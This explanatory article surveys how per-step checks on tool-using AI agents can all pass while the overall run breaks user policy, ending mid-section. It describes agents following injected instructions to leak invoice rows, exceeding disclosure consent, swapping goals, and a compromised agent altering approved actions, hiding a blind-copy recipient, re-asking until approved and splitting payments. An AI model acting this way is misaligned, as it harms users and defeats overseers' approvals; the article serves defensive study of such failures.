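# Proxy failure in multi-step AI agent workflows: when passing each check no longer means the result is right

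## What a check in an agent workflow is supposed to guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and making tool calls over several steps. A tool call is one action on outside software, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. A run is the full sequence of steps from the user's request to the last action. Because a run can access private records and send information to other people, developers add checks that determine whether the agent may take the next step.

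Most of these are local checks, which apply to a single step. A permission rule allows or blocks a type of call, for instance "email may go only to addresses on this list". An approval requires a person (or an automated approver) to accept or refuse a pending action. A unit test checks a piece of the agent's output, usually code, against known answers. A model judge is a second language model that reads a step and returns a verdict. Any of these can serve as a gate, a check that must pass before the workflow moves to its next stage or the agent may declare the task finished.

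Users care about a global condition on the whole workflow, which is that the agent completes the task and stays within what they authorised. Local checks are proxies for that condition. Proxy failure occurs when a check still passes and people still rely on it, but passing no longer implies the condition it stood for.

There are decent reasons to check steps anyway. In ordinary distributed software, programmers fix the order of calls in code, so a reviewer can read the whole sequence before anything runs. An agent chooses its sequence as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as the first difficulty that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent may find a resource or switch tools only after it has seen intermediate results. When the plan is incomplete, no one can approve the whole workflow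 in advance.

Harm happens at identifiable points. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. Reading a record requires access to the source, processing it on a hosted service requires permission to disclose the inputs, and handing the draft to a second agent for review requires permission to share it. The final delivery has its own conditions on content and recipient. Each of these boundaries is a natural place for a check, and the old security principle of complete mediation, which calls for checking every protected operation, supports putting one there. A check at the boundary can also stop an email before it is sent, while a verdict on the finished run comes too late to do so.

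Approving each step does not guarantee that the whole sequence is acceptable. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls per-action authorization the dominant safeguard for tool-using agents, and objects that people who depend on it treat a series of individually approved steps as if the whole series had been approved. None of the six guardrail systems surveyed in the paper compares one run with another. Zhou and Zhang list several research systems that do consult earlier calls in the same run, so it is technically possible for a check to take earlier steps into account.

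### An invoice run that passes every check

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent has the job of reconciling a company's invoices from its suppliers. The user also wants it to email the results to an outside auditor, but as "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads a vendor note containing injected instructions, which are text an outsider has planted for the agent to treat as a command. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, it asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

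The policy allows the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The permission rule therefore passes, and a person who sees only the pending request has little reason to refuse it. The auditor then receives what the user had said not to send.

Even a careful inspection of that last call alone would miss the fault, which lies in how the attachment relates to the rows it came from and to the restriction the user stated at the start. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are evident from the proposed call and its arguments, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the call to earlier events. Sending the file to a prohibited address would be a local violation. Pandey and colleagues formally define a broader category, compositional authorization failure, in which every step of a run passes its local check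 but the run as a whole violates the user's policy.

The example doesn't depend on the planted note. If the agent had pasted the rows into report.csv only to compute the totals beside them, and had never deleted them, the last request and the results of all the checks would look the same.

### Sound and unsound checks

Let S be the set of results that pass a check, and G the set of results that meet the real condition for which the check is a proxy. The check is sound when S lies inside G, so that every result that passes meets the real condition. A result in S but outside G is a false pass. These definitions follow Sunehag (2026), *From Grind to Grasp*, which also calls a test complete when G lies inside S, so that every result that meets the real condition passes.

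Sunehag gives the example of a programming task where the goal is a program that is correct on every input, but the test tries only some inputs. Every correct program passes, so the test is complete. But a lookup table that stores the tested answers and returns a wrong default elsewhere also passes, so the test is unsound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that refuses everything has an empty S and is therefore sound, but such a check is useless.

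A check's pass rate is a poor guide to its soundness. The pass rate minus the true success rate equals the rate of false passes minus the rate of false fails, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. If 80 of 100 runs pass and 80 meet the goal, the check could still have passed 15 bad runs and failed 15 good ones.

Whether a check is sound depends on the workflow as well as the check, as the invoice rule shows. Suppose the rule is "email goes only to the approved auditor", and email is the only way anything leaves the system. In the first workflow, the agent's only data source is a ledger that returns one total per supplier, so the agent can put only totals in report.csv. Every run that passes the rule can therefore disclose only supplier totals, and only to the auditor, so S lies inside G and the rule is a sound check on disclosure.

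Now somebody gives the agent a tool for reading the invoices, perhaps because the totals weren't enough to trace discrepancies. The rule and the list of addresses haven't changed, but a run can now send raw rows to the auditor and still pass. The rule had guaranteed that the content was harmless only because the earlier workflow couldn't send anything else.

G itself must be stated carefully, because a check can't be proved sound against a condition that hasn't been precisely defined. For example, if a supplier has only one invoice in the period, its total equals the amount on that invoice, and the rule "summary totals only" doesn't make clear whether that figure may be shared. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their own definitions of a violation come with no formal guarantee for ambiguous policies.

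### Achievement and legitimacy

The global condition has two parts, achievement and legitimacy, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Achievement means the task got done, and legitimacy means the final action is within what the user authorised, given everything that led up to it.

Suppose the agent reconciles every invoice correctly and sends the auditor report.csv with the right totals, but includes the raw rows on a second page when the user wanted them kept in the system. The agent has achieved the task through an illegitimate action. Now suppose one supplier's invoices fail to load, and the agent skips them without comment and sends the auditor only a table of totals. This action is legitimate because it shares nothing the user wanted kept in the system, but the reconciliation is wrong.

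Zhou and Zhang warn that completing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within its delegated authority. Two routes to the same report may open different files and disclose them to different services, and permission for one route may not cover the other. They also distinguish permissions, grants, approvals and tool availability, which developers tend to confuse. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval confirms a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Tool availability means only that the agent is able to call a tool, and does not establish any of the other three.

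Legitimacy is harder than achievement to judge from a single step, because it depends on history and purpose. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, considers the view that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and what objective it serves. For example, sending report.csv is legitimate if the user asked for the rows. Achievement often leaves traces in the output that a test can sample.

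The two also differ in what happens after a failure. If a test finds the totals wrong before the email goes out, the agent can usually try again. If the agent has already emailed raw rows to the auditor, nobody can recall them. This is one reason tests, which check achievement, tend to come at the end of a stage, while permission rules and approvals, which check legitimacy, come before actions. A workflow can therefore have excellent checks of one kind and almost none of the other, and someone who counts passed checks will not notice.

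### Goodhart's law and its variants

The worry about proxies is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, noted that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the later, better-known paraphrase, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

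*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In its basic model, which closely fits a gate, a regulator who cannot observe the true goal permits exactly those states in which a proxy reaches some threshold. The relation between proxy and goal can then break in the following ways, each with a workflow example.

- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. A program has the agent write ten reconciliations and keeps the one that a model judge rates best, and part of the winner's lead is the judge's mistakes in its favour.
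- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Small discrepancies between ledger and invoices usually indicate careful work, but a team that demands a discrepancy of exactly zero will get reports with an invented balancing entry.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention cuts the link. Good runs used to end with a filled-in review checklist, so a developer makes the software fill it in automatically, and the checklist stops being evidence of review.
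- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the proxy. The author of the vendor note knows that approvers look at the recipient and the file name, and writes instructions that leave both alone.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable for any inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how much it matters in the simple case where the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation can reach zero, which makes further selection useless (they call this "weak Goodhart"), or turn negative, which makes further selection harmful ("strong Goodhart").

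They estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selection can become counter-productive once it keeps less than about the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Picking the best of ten drafts keeps only the top 10%, which is past both limits. No one has shown that model judges' errors are heavy-tailed, so these figures are more a warning about best-of-many selection than a prediction.

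For pass-or-fail checks, Sunehag states that if passing an unsound test takes less work than both passing it and meeting the goal, then every way of passing with the least work misses the goal. The lookup table is the obvious example. In the invoice workflow, dumping rows into a file may well take less work than computing totals from them.

### Proxy failure with and without pressure

The term "proxy failure" comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza, 2023, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*), which uses it as a single name for Goodhart's law and its many relatives in economics, biology and machine learning. The article's opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for each dead rat and later for each tail. Residents delivered tails by the thousand, but tailless rats appeared in the streets, and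 some people bred rats for the income. The article uses "failure" as in "market failure", meaning that the proxy diverges from the goal but doesn't necessarily become worthless.

John and colleagues argue that a proxy tends to diverge from its goal under two conditions: performance on the proxy has consequences, which creates feedback, and the system is complex enough to contain ways of satisfying the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. An agent workflow often meets both conditions. Sunehag describes a common arrangement in which a controller program requests a candidate answer from a model, checks it against tests or a verifier, and then either returns it or tries again. This feedback loop selects for whatever passes. No intention to cheat is necessary, John and colleagues stress, since even random sampling will eventually find a shortcut that satisfies the proxy.

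However, proxies under pressure to diverge from their goal do not always do so. John and colleagues note that some proxies have a direct causal tie to the goal, such as biological signals that an animal cannot fake, and these stay reliable under pressure. The auditor rule in the totals-only workflow was roughly this kind of proxy, because no number of retries could have produced a passing run that leaked a raw row.

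The new tool broke that rule by changing the steps around the check, which enlarged the set of runs that could pass it. Nobody optimised against the recipient list, so the standard account of people gaming a target doesn't apply. John and colleagues allow for this kind of failure. A proxy reflects a finite set of past environments, so they expect even random change in a complex environment to promote divergence between the proxy and its goal. This failure is also close to Goodhart's original concern. *Building less-flawed metrics*, an article on the design of measurement systems, contrasts the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw participants exploiting metrics, with Goodhart, who saw inferences about a system break down when its rules change.

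For agents, this route to failure may deserve more attention than gaming, because the conditions around a check change constantly. An agent may choose a different plan from one day to the next, or a developer may add a tool. Zhou and Zhang also raise the case of a contact's address changing while an approved message waits in a queue. *Permitted but Unauthorized* reports a case with no adversary, in which a deployed monitor of delegated work missed harm that reached its target through an authorised action.

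Two other kinds of failure can look the same from outside, because they also send raw rows to the wrong person despite a check. In a bypass, the check never runs. For example, the approval step covers the email tool, but the agent uploads report.csv with a command-line program. This is a gap in complete mediation, and the fix is to cover the second path. In a coding error, the check runs but computes the wrong thing. For example, the rule should compare whole addresses but compares only the part after the @ sign, so a stranger at the auditor's firm passes. A programmer can fix that in an afternoon.

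In proxy failure, the check runs on the right call and returns the verdict its author intended, so better code would not help. Someone has to change what the check takes into account, or restrict what the workflow can do until S falls inside G again. Proxy failure can be hard to tell from a coding error when nobody wrote down what the check was for. A rough test is to show the check's author the pending call without its history and ask whether the verdict is correct. For report.csv the answer is yes, which suggests proxy failure.

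## How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Pandey and colleagues define compositional authorization failure using a simple model of an agent. The model has a state, which records facts about the agent's surroundings, and a set of actions. Each action has a guard, a test of the current state that decides whether the agent may take that action. A run is locally authorized if each action's guard held when the agent took that action.

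Let a run consist of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and let sᵢ be the state just before aᵢ. The failure occurs when auth(sᵢ, aᵢ) is true for every i but the run as a whole violates the user's global policy Φ. Together, the guards act as a single check on the run, and each such failure is a false pass of that check.

### The five parts of the policy

Pandey and colleagues take the five parts of Φ from earlier work on access control and privacy. Their running example is a scheduling assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting and may share when the user is free or busy. The illustrations below extend that example.

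- Intent: the agent's actions stay within the user's task. An assistant that finds a meeting time and then declines an unrelated dinner invitation has left the task.
- Purpose: what the agent discloses depends only on information that the purpose entitles it to use. The assistant may offer Wednesday at ten because that slot is free. It may not switch the offer to eleven because it has read that Tuesday's appointment is a job interview.
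- Provenance: the agent's output does not come from untrusted or off-limits sources in ways the policy forbids. The assistant should not copy a video link from a stranger's email into the invitation.
- Consent: disclosures stay within what the user agreed to share, both in each action and in total. Someone who agreed to share three free slots has not agreed to share the whole week, whether it goes out in one email or in five.
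- Delegation: the agent uses authority that someone passed to it only after confirming that the authority still holds. If a manager let the assistant book her calendar in March, it has to check again before booking in June.

An agent that did nothing would satisfy all five parts, so Φ covers legitimacy but not achievement. A single run is enough to judge four of the parts, but a violation of the fifth, purpose, may show only when someone compares two runs.

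### Disclosures that add up

Suppose the user agrees to share three calendar slots in total, and the developer adds a rule that no message may offer more than two. The agent writes to three colleagues and offers each of them two slots that it offers to no one else. Each message follows the rule, but the agent has shared six slots in total, three more than the user allowed.

| Message | Slots offered | Rule: at most two per message | Total so far | Consent: at most three in total |
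|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | passes | 2 | kept |
| 2 | 2 | passes | 4 | broken |
| 3 | 2 | passes | 6 | broken |

The agent has now shared six slots, twice the three the user agreed to, and every message passed the rule. The second message broke the limit, but a reviewer comparing it with the first would find no new kind of content in it. Someone also has to decide how to count slots. If the agent had offered the same two slots to all three colleagues, it would have disclosed two facts about the calendar, or six if each recipient counts separately. The limit of "three slots in total" doesn't specify which count applies.

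*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines a similar idea, compositional privacy harm, by three conditions. Each step is lawful on its own, each step is necessary for the harm, and the chain carries information out of the setting in which the person shared it, with a real effect on them. In its everyday example, a person confides in a friend, the friend mentions the matter at a dinner, and a guest later repeats it to the person's employer. Whether the friend already did wrong at the dinner depends on the rule one applies to friends. Similarly, stricter local checks on single steps leave fewer failures that arise only from combining them.

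The necessity condition is stricter than anything in Pandey and colleagues' definition. In the calendar run, deleting the third message still leaves a total of four, so it wasn't necessary. Taken alone, the first two messages meet the condition, because deleting either one reduces the total to two.

Counting works for slots because each slot reveals about as much as any other, but leaks of other information can't simply be added up. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a sequence of agents, each of which holds a secret Sᵢ and passes on an output Oᵢ. It measures leakage by the mutual information I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ), the amount by which the output reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret, and requires I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ for each agent. It finds that the whole sequence can leak much more than these local limits suggest, because later agents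 reuse and transform what earlier ones passed on.

Separate facts can also reveal something together that none of them reveals alone. For example, one agent might confirm that an employee leaves early every Thursday, and another that the firm's insurer pays a clinic that treats kidney patients on Thursdays. Together, these facts suggest that the employee has kidney disease. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested scenarios in which no single agent can see the sensitive attribute, but a questioner can derive it from several answers. The questioner was given a correct plan for what to ask, so the results are close to the most that could leak, and an ordinary curious user would probably learn less. Counting the facts disclosed would do little to stop such a questioner, since two facts may reveal more than twenty. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, calls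 composition the outcome "least addressed by per-step controls".

A cumulative leak rate can rise even when no permitted steps have combined into a forbidden result. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports results on CIMemories, a benchmark in which a user's personal details build up in memory over successive tasks, and a detail that suits one task may be out of place in the next. For a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share of details it had ever leaked improperly reached about 26% after 48 tasks, while a version trained to judge which details suit a task stayed below 5%. Each leak was already wrong in the task where it happened, so a good enough check on single disclosures could in principle have stopped them all, unlike the calendar messages.

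### When checks on single steps are enough

Local checks are enough when the global policy reduces to a test p on single actions, so that a run satisfies the policy exactly when every action in it passes p. "Never email anyone outside the company" is such a policy, and so is "no message offers more than two slots". If the guards test p, no sequence of permitted steps can violate the policy.

No test on single messages can capture a limit on the total, such as "at most three slots". The test must accept a message that offers two slots, because a run with only that message is allowed. But it will then accept a second message like it, which brings the total to four. A stricter test also fails if the agent may send any number of messages, because a test that accepts a one-slot message will accept four of them. To guarantee the limit, a test that looks only at the message must reject every message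 that offers a slot, and an assistant under that rule can't arrange a meeting. One could allow one slot per message and three messages per task, but then something has to count the messages.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, use two actions, a and b, to prove that checking each action against a fixed list cannot enforce every policy. Their example policy allows a run with no actions, only a, or only b, but forbids a followed by b. A check that uses only the current action and a fixed list of permitted ones must treat b the same way whether or not a came before. If it allows b, it lets the forbidden run through, and if it blocks b, it also blocks the permitted run of b alone.

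A guard can prevent this if it can check what earlier steps disclosed. In Pandey and colleagues' model, a guard may read the state, so a developer can add a field that records the slots shared so far and have the guard refuse any message that would take the total past three. The guard still decides one step at a time, and it enforces this policy exactly. But this works only if someone knew in advance which quantity to track, and if every route of disclosure updates the field. If the agent can also type free slots into a shared document, and only the email tool updates the count, the guard will keep approving messages after the agent has shared more than three slots.

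### Two allowed changes that clash

A counter doesn't help when the violation comes from combining two different actions. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has to find out why a software release failed. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the program and to direct live customer traffic to the selected version, but the user's policy forbids doing both unless a review comes first.

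The safe run selects the unreviewed version, records a review and then directs the traffic, while the unsafe run does the same without recording a review. Both end with the same permitted action, so a guard that checks only that action can't distinguish them. It also needs a record of which version the agent selected and whether the review is still outstanding.

In Zhu and Wang's example, the agent also replaces its goal with an easier one, "production responds", and its plan no longer includes the review. They therefore propose checking each new subgoal against the original task, in addition to checking each action.

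### Restricted data that changes form

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent asked to produce an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. It has permission to make each of these calls, but the email sends out some of the salary data, which was for internal use only. The paper calls this permission laundering and stresses that it can happen in ordinary work without any attack.

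A program could have compared the report.csv file that went to the auditor with the invoice rows, because the file was a copy of them. The same comparison may not work for a summary, which may share no cell or sentence with its source. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, point out that an agent delegating a task restates it in its own words, which often leaves a protected value paraphrased. When they tested a filter on messages between agents, 95.5% of the disclosures that got past it were ones the detector had missed.

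The guard here needs a record of which data the text came from. Even with that record, it shouldn't always block the text. An average over two hundred salaries reveals almost nothing about any one person, while an average over two lets either colleague work out the other's pay. A rule that blocks everything derived from the spreadsheet would block both averages. Jiang and colleagues' remedy limits where each piece of data may go, and that limit can tighten as the data moves but never loosen.

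### Approved changes to the agent's tools

Approvals of an agent's tools, data sources and permissions, given weeks or months apart, can also add up to a forbidden result. *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026) describes "composition drift", in which these components move away from what was originally approved. This drift is dangerous when each change was acceptable on its own but the combination lets the agent do something the organisation's policy forbids.

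In Campbell's account, each change to an agent's components comes with a declared grant, which is what the reviewer believed the change would permit. The failure occurs when every grant was within policy at the time of its approval, but the approved components together could now do something the policy doesn't allow. This can happen because two sets of components can do things together that neither can do alone. Campbell distinguishes what the agent could do in principle from what it can actually do, since other controls may still block the extra capability.

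In the worked case, an agent may read one dataset and write summaries of it. Reviewers then approve three changes:

1. It may create temporary stores for the first dataset.
2. It may read a second, sensitive dataset.
3. It may delegate work to a child agent, which inherits its permissions.

The agent ends up building a permanent searchable index of the second dataset, and the child agent holds a standing credential to query it. A matching harmless case also has three changes (another summarising tool, a looser rate limit and a formatting tool), but they give the agent no forbidden capability, so counting changes would not distinguish the two cases.

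The harmful case is an imperfect example because some of the agent's steps weren't permitted. Reviewers approved the stores only for the first dataset and only for a limited time, and the agent broke both restrictions. Software that enforced the grant as written would have stopped the index at the first step, so part of the problem is lax enforcement. The invoice workflow is a better example because even software that enforced both approvals exactly, for email to the auditor and later for the invoice-reading tool, would let the agent send raw rows.

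Campbell's paper has not been peer reviewed and contains no experiment, and it acknowledges that the basic observation is old. Banks and accounting departments have long kept certain pairs of permissions apart, so that no one can both create a supplier and pay it. Security tools also search networks of permissions for combinations that would let an intruder in. Those methods examine the permissions as they stand on a given day. Campbell wants to check the whole accumulated set at every approval, so that a change that would give the agent a forbidden capability triggers a new review before the agent uses it.

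### Violations that a monitor can stop in time

A safety property forbids something bad, and every violation of it becomes definite at some point during the run. The steps up to that point form a finite bad prefix, which no later steps can repair. In the calendar run, the first two messages are a bad prefix because nothing the agent does later can make the colleagues forget the fourth slot.

"The agent eventually sends the invitation" is a liveness property. However long the agent has run without sending an invitation, it may still send one later, so a monitor can never report a violation. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. "The agent sends the invitation within twenty steps" is violated once twenty steps pass without an invitation.

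Pandey and colleagues prove that intent, consent, delegation and the basic form of provenance are safety properties of single runs. A run violates intent at the first action outside the task, consent at the first disclosure beyond the agreed scope or total, delegation at the first use of authority that nobody reconfirmed, and basic provenance at the first output written from a forbidden source. A monitor that keeps the right records can therefore block that step, and it needs to watch only the current run to enforce these four parts of the policy.

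Few existing designs keep the record that accumulated consent requires. Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails and credited only two with covering it, Fides and SAFEFLOW, which are research systems that attach security labels to data. They assessed the published designs, giving them the benefit of the doubt, and did not run the software.

### A live test of accumulated consent

Pandey and colleagues also tested this on a working agent by giving Qwen3-30B, an open-weights model, a calendar task in which a series of permitted disclosures could together exceed the user's consent. They ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions, and every action in every run was individually authorised.

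The agent exceeded the consent in 22 of 60 runs with no guard, or 37% (95% confidence interval 26% to 49%). With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85). Each disclosure served the purpose of arranging a meeting, so that guard had little basis for blocking it. There were no violations in 60 runs with a guard that tracked the total and refused disclosures beyond the limit.

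That last figure of zero is what correct software should produce, because the guard enforces the same limit that defines the failure, and Pandey and colleagues read it that way. The guard also blocked none of the 60 runs in either of two harmless control conditions. This is more informative, although a true rate of wrongful blocks as high as 4.9% would still be compatible with that result. The intent guard's failure is the more useful finding for developers, because "does this action fit the task?" is a natural question to ask a model judge, and here the answer made almost no difference.

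A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the consent, but with 60 runs per condition, its true rate of doing so in each condition could still be nearly 5%. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within a narrow consent in all ten runs, though its true rate of exceeding it could still be as high as 26%. When the researchers made the user's instruction vague, the model asked for clarification before calling any tool.

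Pandey and colleagues conclude that agents that were safe in these tests were safe because of the model's behaviour, since no monitor had caught anything. A developer can therefore lose that safety by replacing the model. Qwen and Gemma passed the same local checks, but someone who replaced Gemma with Qwen in this task would go from no observed violations to violations in more than one run in three, without changing a rule or seeing a check fail.

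Relying on the model's behaviour still has some merit. The guard that tracked the total needed a number to enforce, and people seldom tell an assistant how many free slots it may reveal. Claude handled a case with no set number by asking the user. It would be sensible to use both approaches, with the guard enforcing whatever limits people have written down. The test covers one synthetic task and two models, so it doesn't show how often calendar assistants overshare in practice.

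### How common the problem is in real applications

The broadest count comes from a software-testing study, *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. It confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities across 19 of the applications. Of these, 302 required several tools together and 63 required only one. When Wu and colleagues switched off the part of their system that looks for chains of tools, it found only 63 vulnerabilities. Jiang and colleagues incorrectly cite all 365 as involving several tools.

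Testing one tool at a time would evidently miss many flaws. The ratio of nearly five to one is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues designed their system to search for chains, and a set of tools allows many more chains than there are tools, so any such count tends to favor multi-tool flaws. The flaws are also all of one type, in which input from a malicious user or an outside source travels through several tools to a high-impact operation. This type falls mostly under provenance in the five-part policy, and the count does not measure accumulated consent or composition drift. The researchers also provoked the flaws on purpose rather than observing them in real incidents, and they note that network restrictions or missing credentials could prevent some of them in a given installation.

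Ogundoyin and Ikram measured leakage without an attacker in 485 scenarios. In each, a user discloses a protected value to an agent that is allowed to have it, and that agent coordinates with others. In systems with more than two agents, protected values reached the added agents, which were not authorized to see them, at a rate of up to 52.2%. The rate for two agents is automatically 0%, since there are no added agents. Changing only the software framework changed the amount of leakage by a factor of about 150, so a rate measured in one system is a poor guide to the rate in another.

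## How an approval comes apart from the action it authorised

An approver judges a description of an action, usually some time before the action happens. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier's invoice, number 4711, and a manager approves. The manager relies on five things, and any of them can fail while the log still shows a valid approval.

| What the manager relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|
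| The description matches the pending call | The agent's summary leaves out a second payee |
| The call that runs is the call that was pending | The agent changes the account number after the manager accepts |
| The facts behind the decision still hold | The company blocklists the supplier before the payment runs |
| One approval allows one payment | The bank's reply gets lost, and the agent pays again |
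| The call changes only what it describes | A rule inside the database also creates a notification |

The last three rows adapt an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system called EffectMatch to handle these cases.

### The gap between check and use

Programmers speak of a gap between time of check and time of use, in which a condition that a program has checked changes before the program relies on it. In the textbook case, a program confirms that a file name refers to a harmless file, but an attacker points the name at a password file before the program opens it.

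An approver accepts a particular action based on the state of the world at that moment, and the software acts later. The approval justifies the software's action only if it is the same action the approver accepted and everything the approver relied on is still true when the software acts.

Agents tend to widen this gap. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan, and that a user may withdraw an approval before the agent acts on it. One remedy is to check again at the moment of use. ZTAC, a system in their survey, identifies the object a request refers to, then confirms during execution that the operation reaches that object.

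Checking again can also block legitimate work. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reversed permissions partway through a task. Agents that used a saved copy of the old policy carried out a wrong action in 120 of 240 cases and completed none of the 120 actions that the new policy allowed. When the agents reread the policy before proposing an action, they carried out one wrong action and completed all 120 allowed ones. Adding a gate that checked each proposal against the current policy version prevented the remaining wrong action, but let through only 83 of the 120 allowed actions.

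In a separate test, the researchers gave agents one chance to repair an outdated proposal, and none of the 120 allowed actions went through. It therefore seems better to refresh the facts before the agent proposes anything, and to keep the gate as a backstop.

### What an approval must do to count as a second factor

Vendors often present agent approvals as a form of multi-factor authentication. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) take that claim literally. A code from a phone protects an account because a thief who has stolen the password still doesn't have the phone. If the victim types the password and the code into the same fake web page, the thief gets both, and the second factor adds no protection.

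Their criterion requires that a compromised agent be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval commit to exactly the action that executes, so that nobody can use it for a different one.

The second part comes from European regulatory standards for remote payments. As Kodathala and colleagues describe them, the code that authenticates a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. For example, a code issued to pay a florist 50 euros can't be used to send a stranger 5,000 euros.

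Many agent approvals fail to establish who gave the approval or which action it covers. If the agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer. Kodathala and colleagues recount a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the outsider who had requested the reset gave both confirmations. A one-time code from a phone contains nothing about the action, so an attacker can use it to approve any call. An approval for a whole session or tool also doesn't specify the details of each action.

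### Effect binding and trusted rendering

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), intended to meet both parts. It uses a gateway, a program that runs on a separate machine the agent cannot control.

1. The agent sends its proposed call to the gateway. The gateway rewrites it in a standard form, Δ, which lists the tool, every argument, every recipient or other target, the session and an expiry time.
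2. The gateway computes h = H(Δ), a short digest that in practice changes whenever anything in Δ changes.
3. The gateway's own code produces an approval card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user accepts, the phone signs a message that contains h, an approval number and a random value for one use.
5. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the Δ it stored. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the digests differ and nothing runs.

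Effect binding means the signature covers the whole action and the gateway executes only that action. Trusted rendering means trusted code writes what the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues mainly contribute the attacks and measurements. They do not claim to have invented either technique, and they credit earlier designs, including one from Microsoft, with binding approvals in much the same way.

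The test of binding used a compromised agent that attacked after the user had given approval. The agent changed the arguments, reused a spent approval, extended an "allow similar" permission to a new recipient, or redirected a file link. All four attacks succeeded every time against an approval tied only to the session, and none succeeded against ASU. ASU's design should rule out these attacks, so the result mainly confirms that the software works.

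Binding doesn't help if the approver was misled about the action. In one example, a user asks a compromised agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an address it controls and describes everything except the copy. Kodathala and colleagues gave this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 accepted it when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw the card, whose title listed both recipients.

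Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when judging from the description and 98% when judging from the card. The card also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none from the description. Most of those refusals objected to placeholder text the researchers had substituted for real message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

A larger test used 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are used to hijack an agent. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user wanted. When a simulated approver compared what it was shown with the task, 54% of attacks succeeded if the agent wrote the description and 3% if the gateway wrote it. When a simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation, 54% succeeded even with the gateway's description. Removing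 the explanation reduced this to 5%.

The payment rule also needs some extension to cover agents, because amount and payee are most of what matters in a payment, but an email has a body, attachments and other recipients. In a test where the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card. All the approvers in these experiments were programs, so the results do not measure how often people would notice the same attacks.

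Showing the card on a phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's own computer. But none of the attacks tampered with that computer's display, and a separate device would help mainly against attacks that do.

### Reused approvals and repeated requests

An "allow similar" button is designed to let one approval cover several actions. ASU restricts it by fixing the recipients and accounts and capping the number of uses. The restricted button stopped the attack when the simulated approver was attentive, but raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one click also approved the later uses.

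A compromised agent can also keep asking until somebody says yes. ASU limits the rate of requests and locks the agent out after three refusals, but this attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver that sometimes missed things. The agent can also avoid asking by splitting a payment into pieces below the amount that requires approval. This worked every time until the policy also limited the total.

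Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, the software in which developers build and run agents. They could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes, so someone with access to that state can replace the action and then send a bare "approve".

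Five mechanisms also failed to limit an approval to a single use. They ran an approved call a second time if someone restored an earlier copy of the run's state and resumed from there. The audit covers each product's documented approval feature, so a careful developer could close several of these gaps. New releases may also change the results.

### EffectMatch: approving a result

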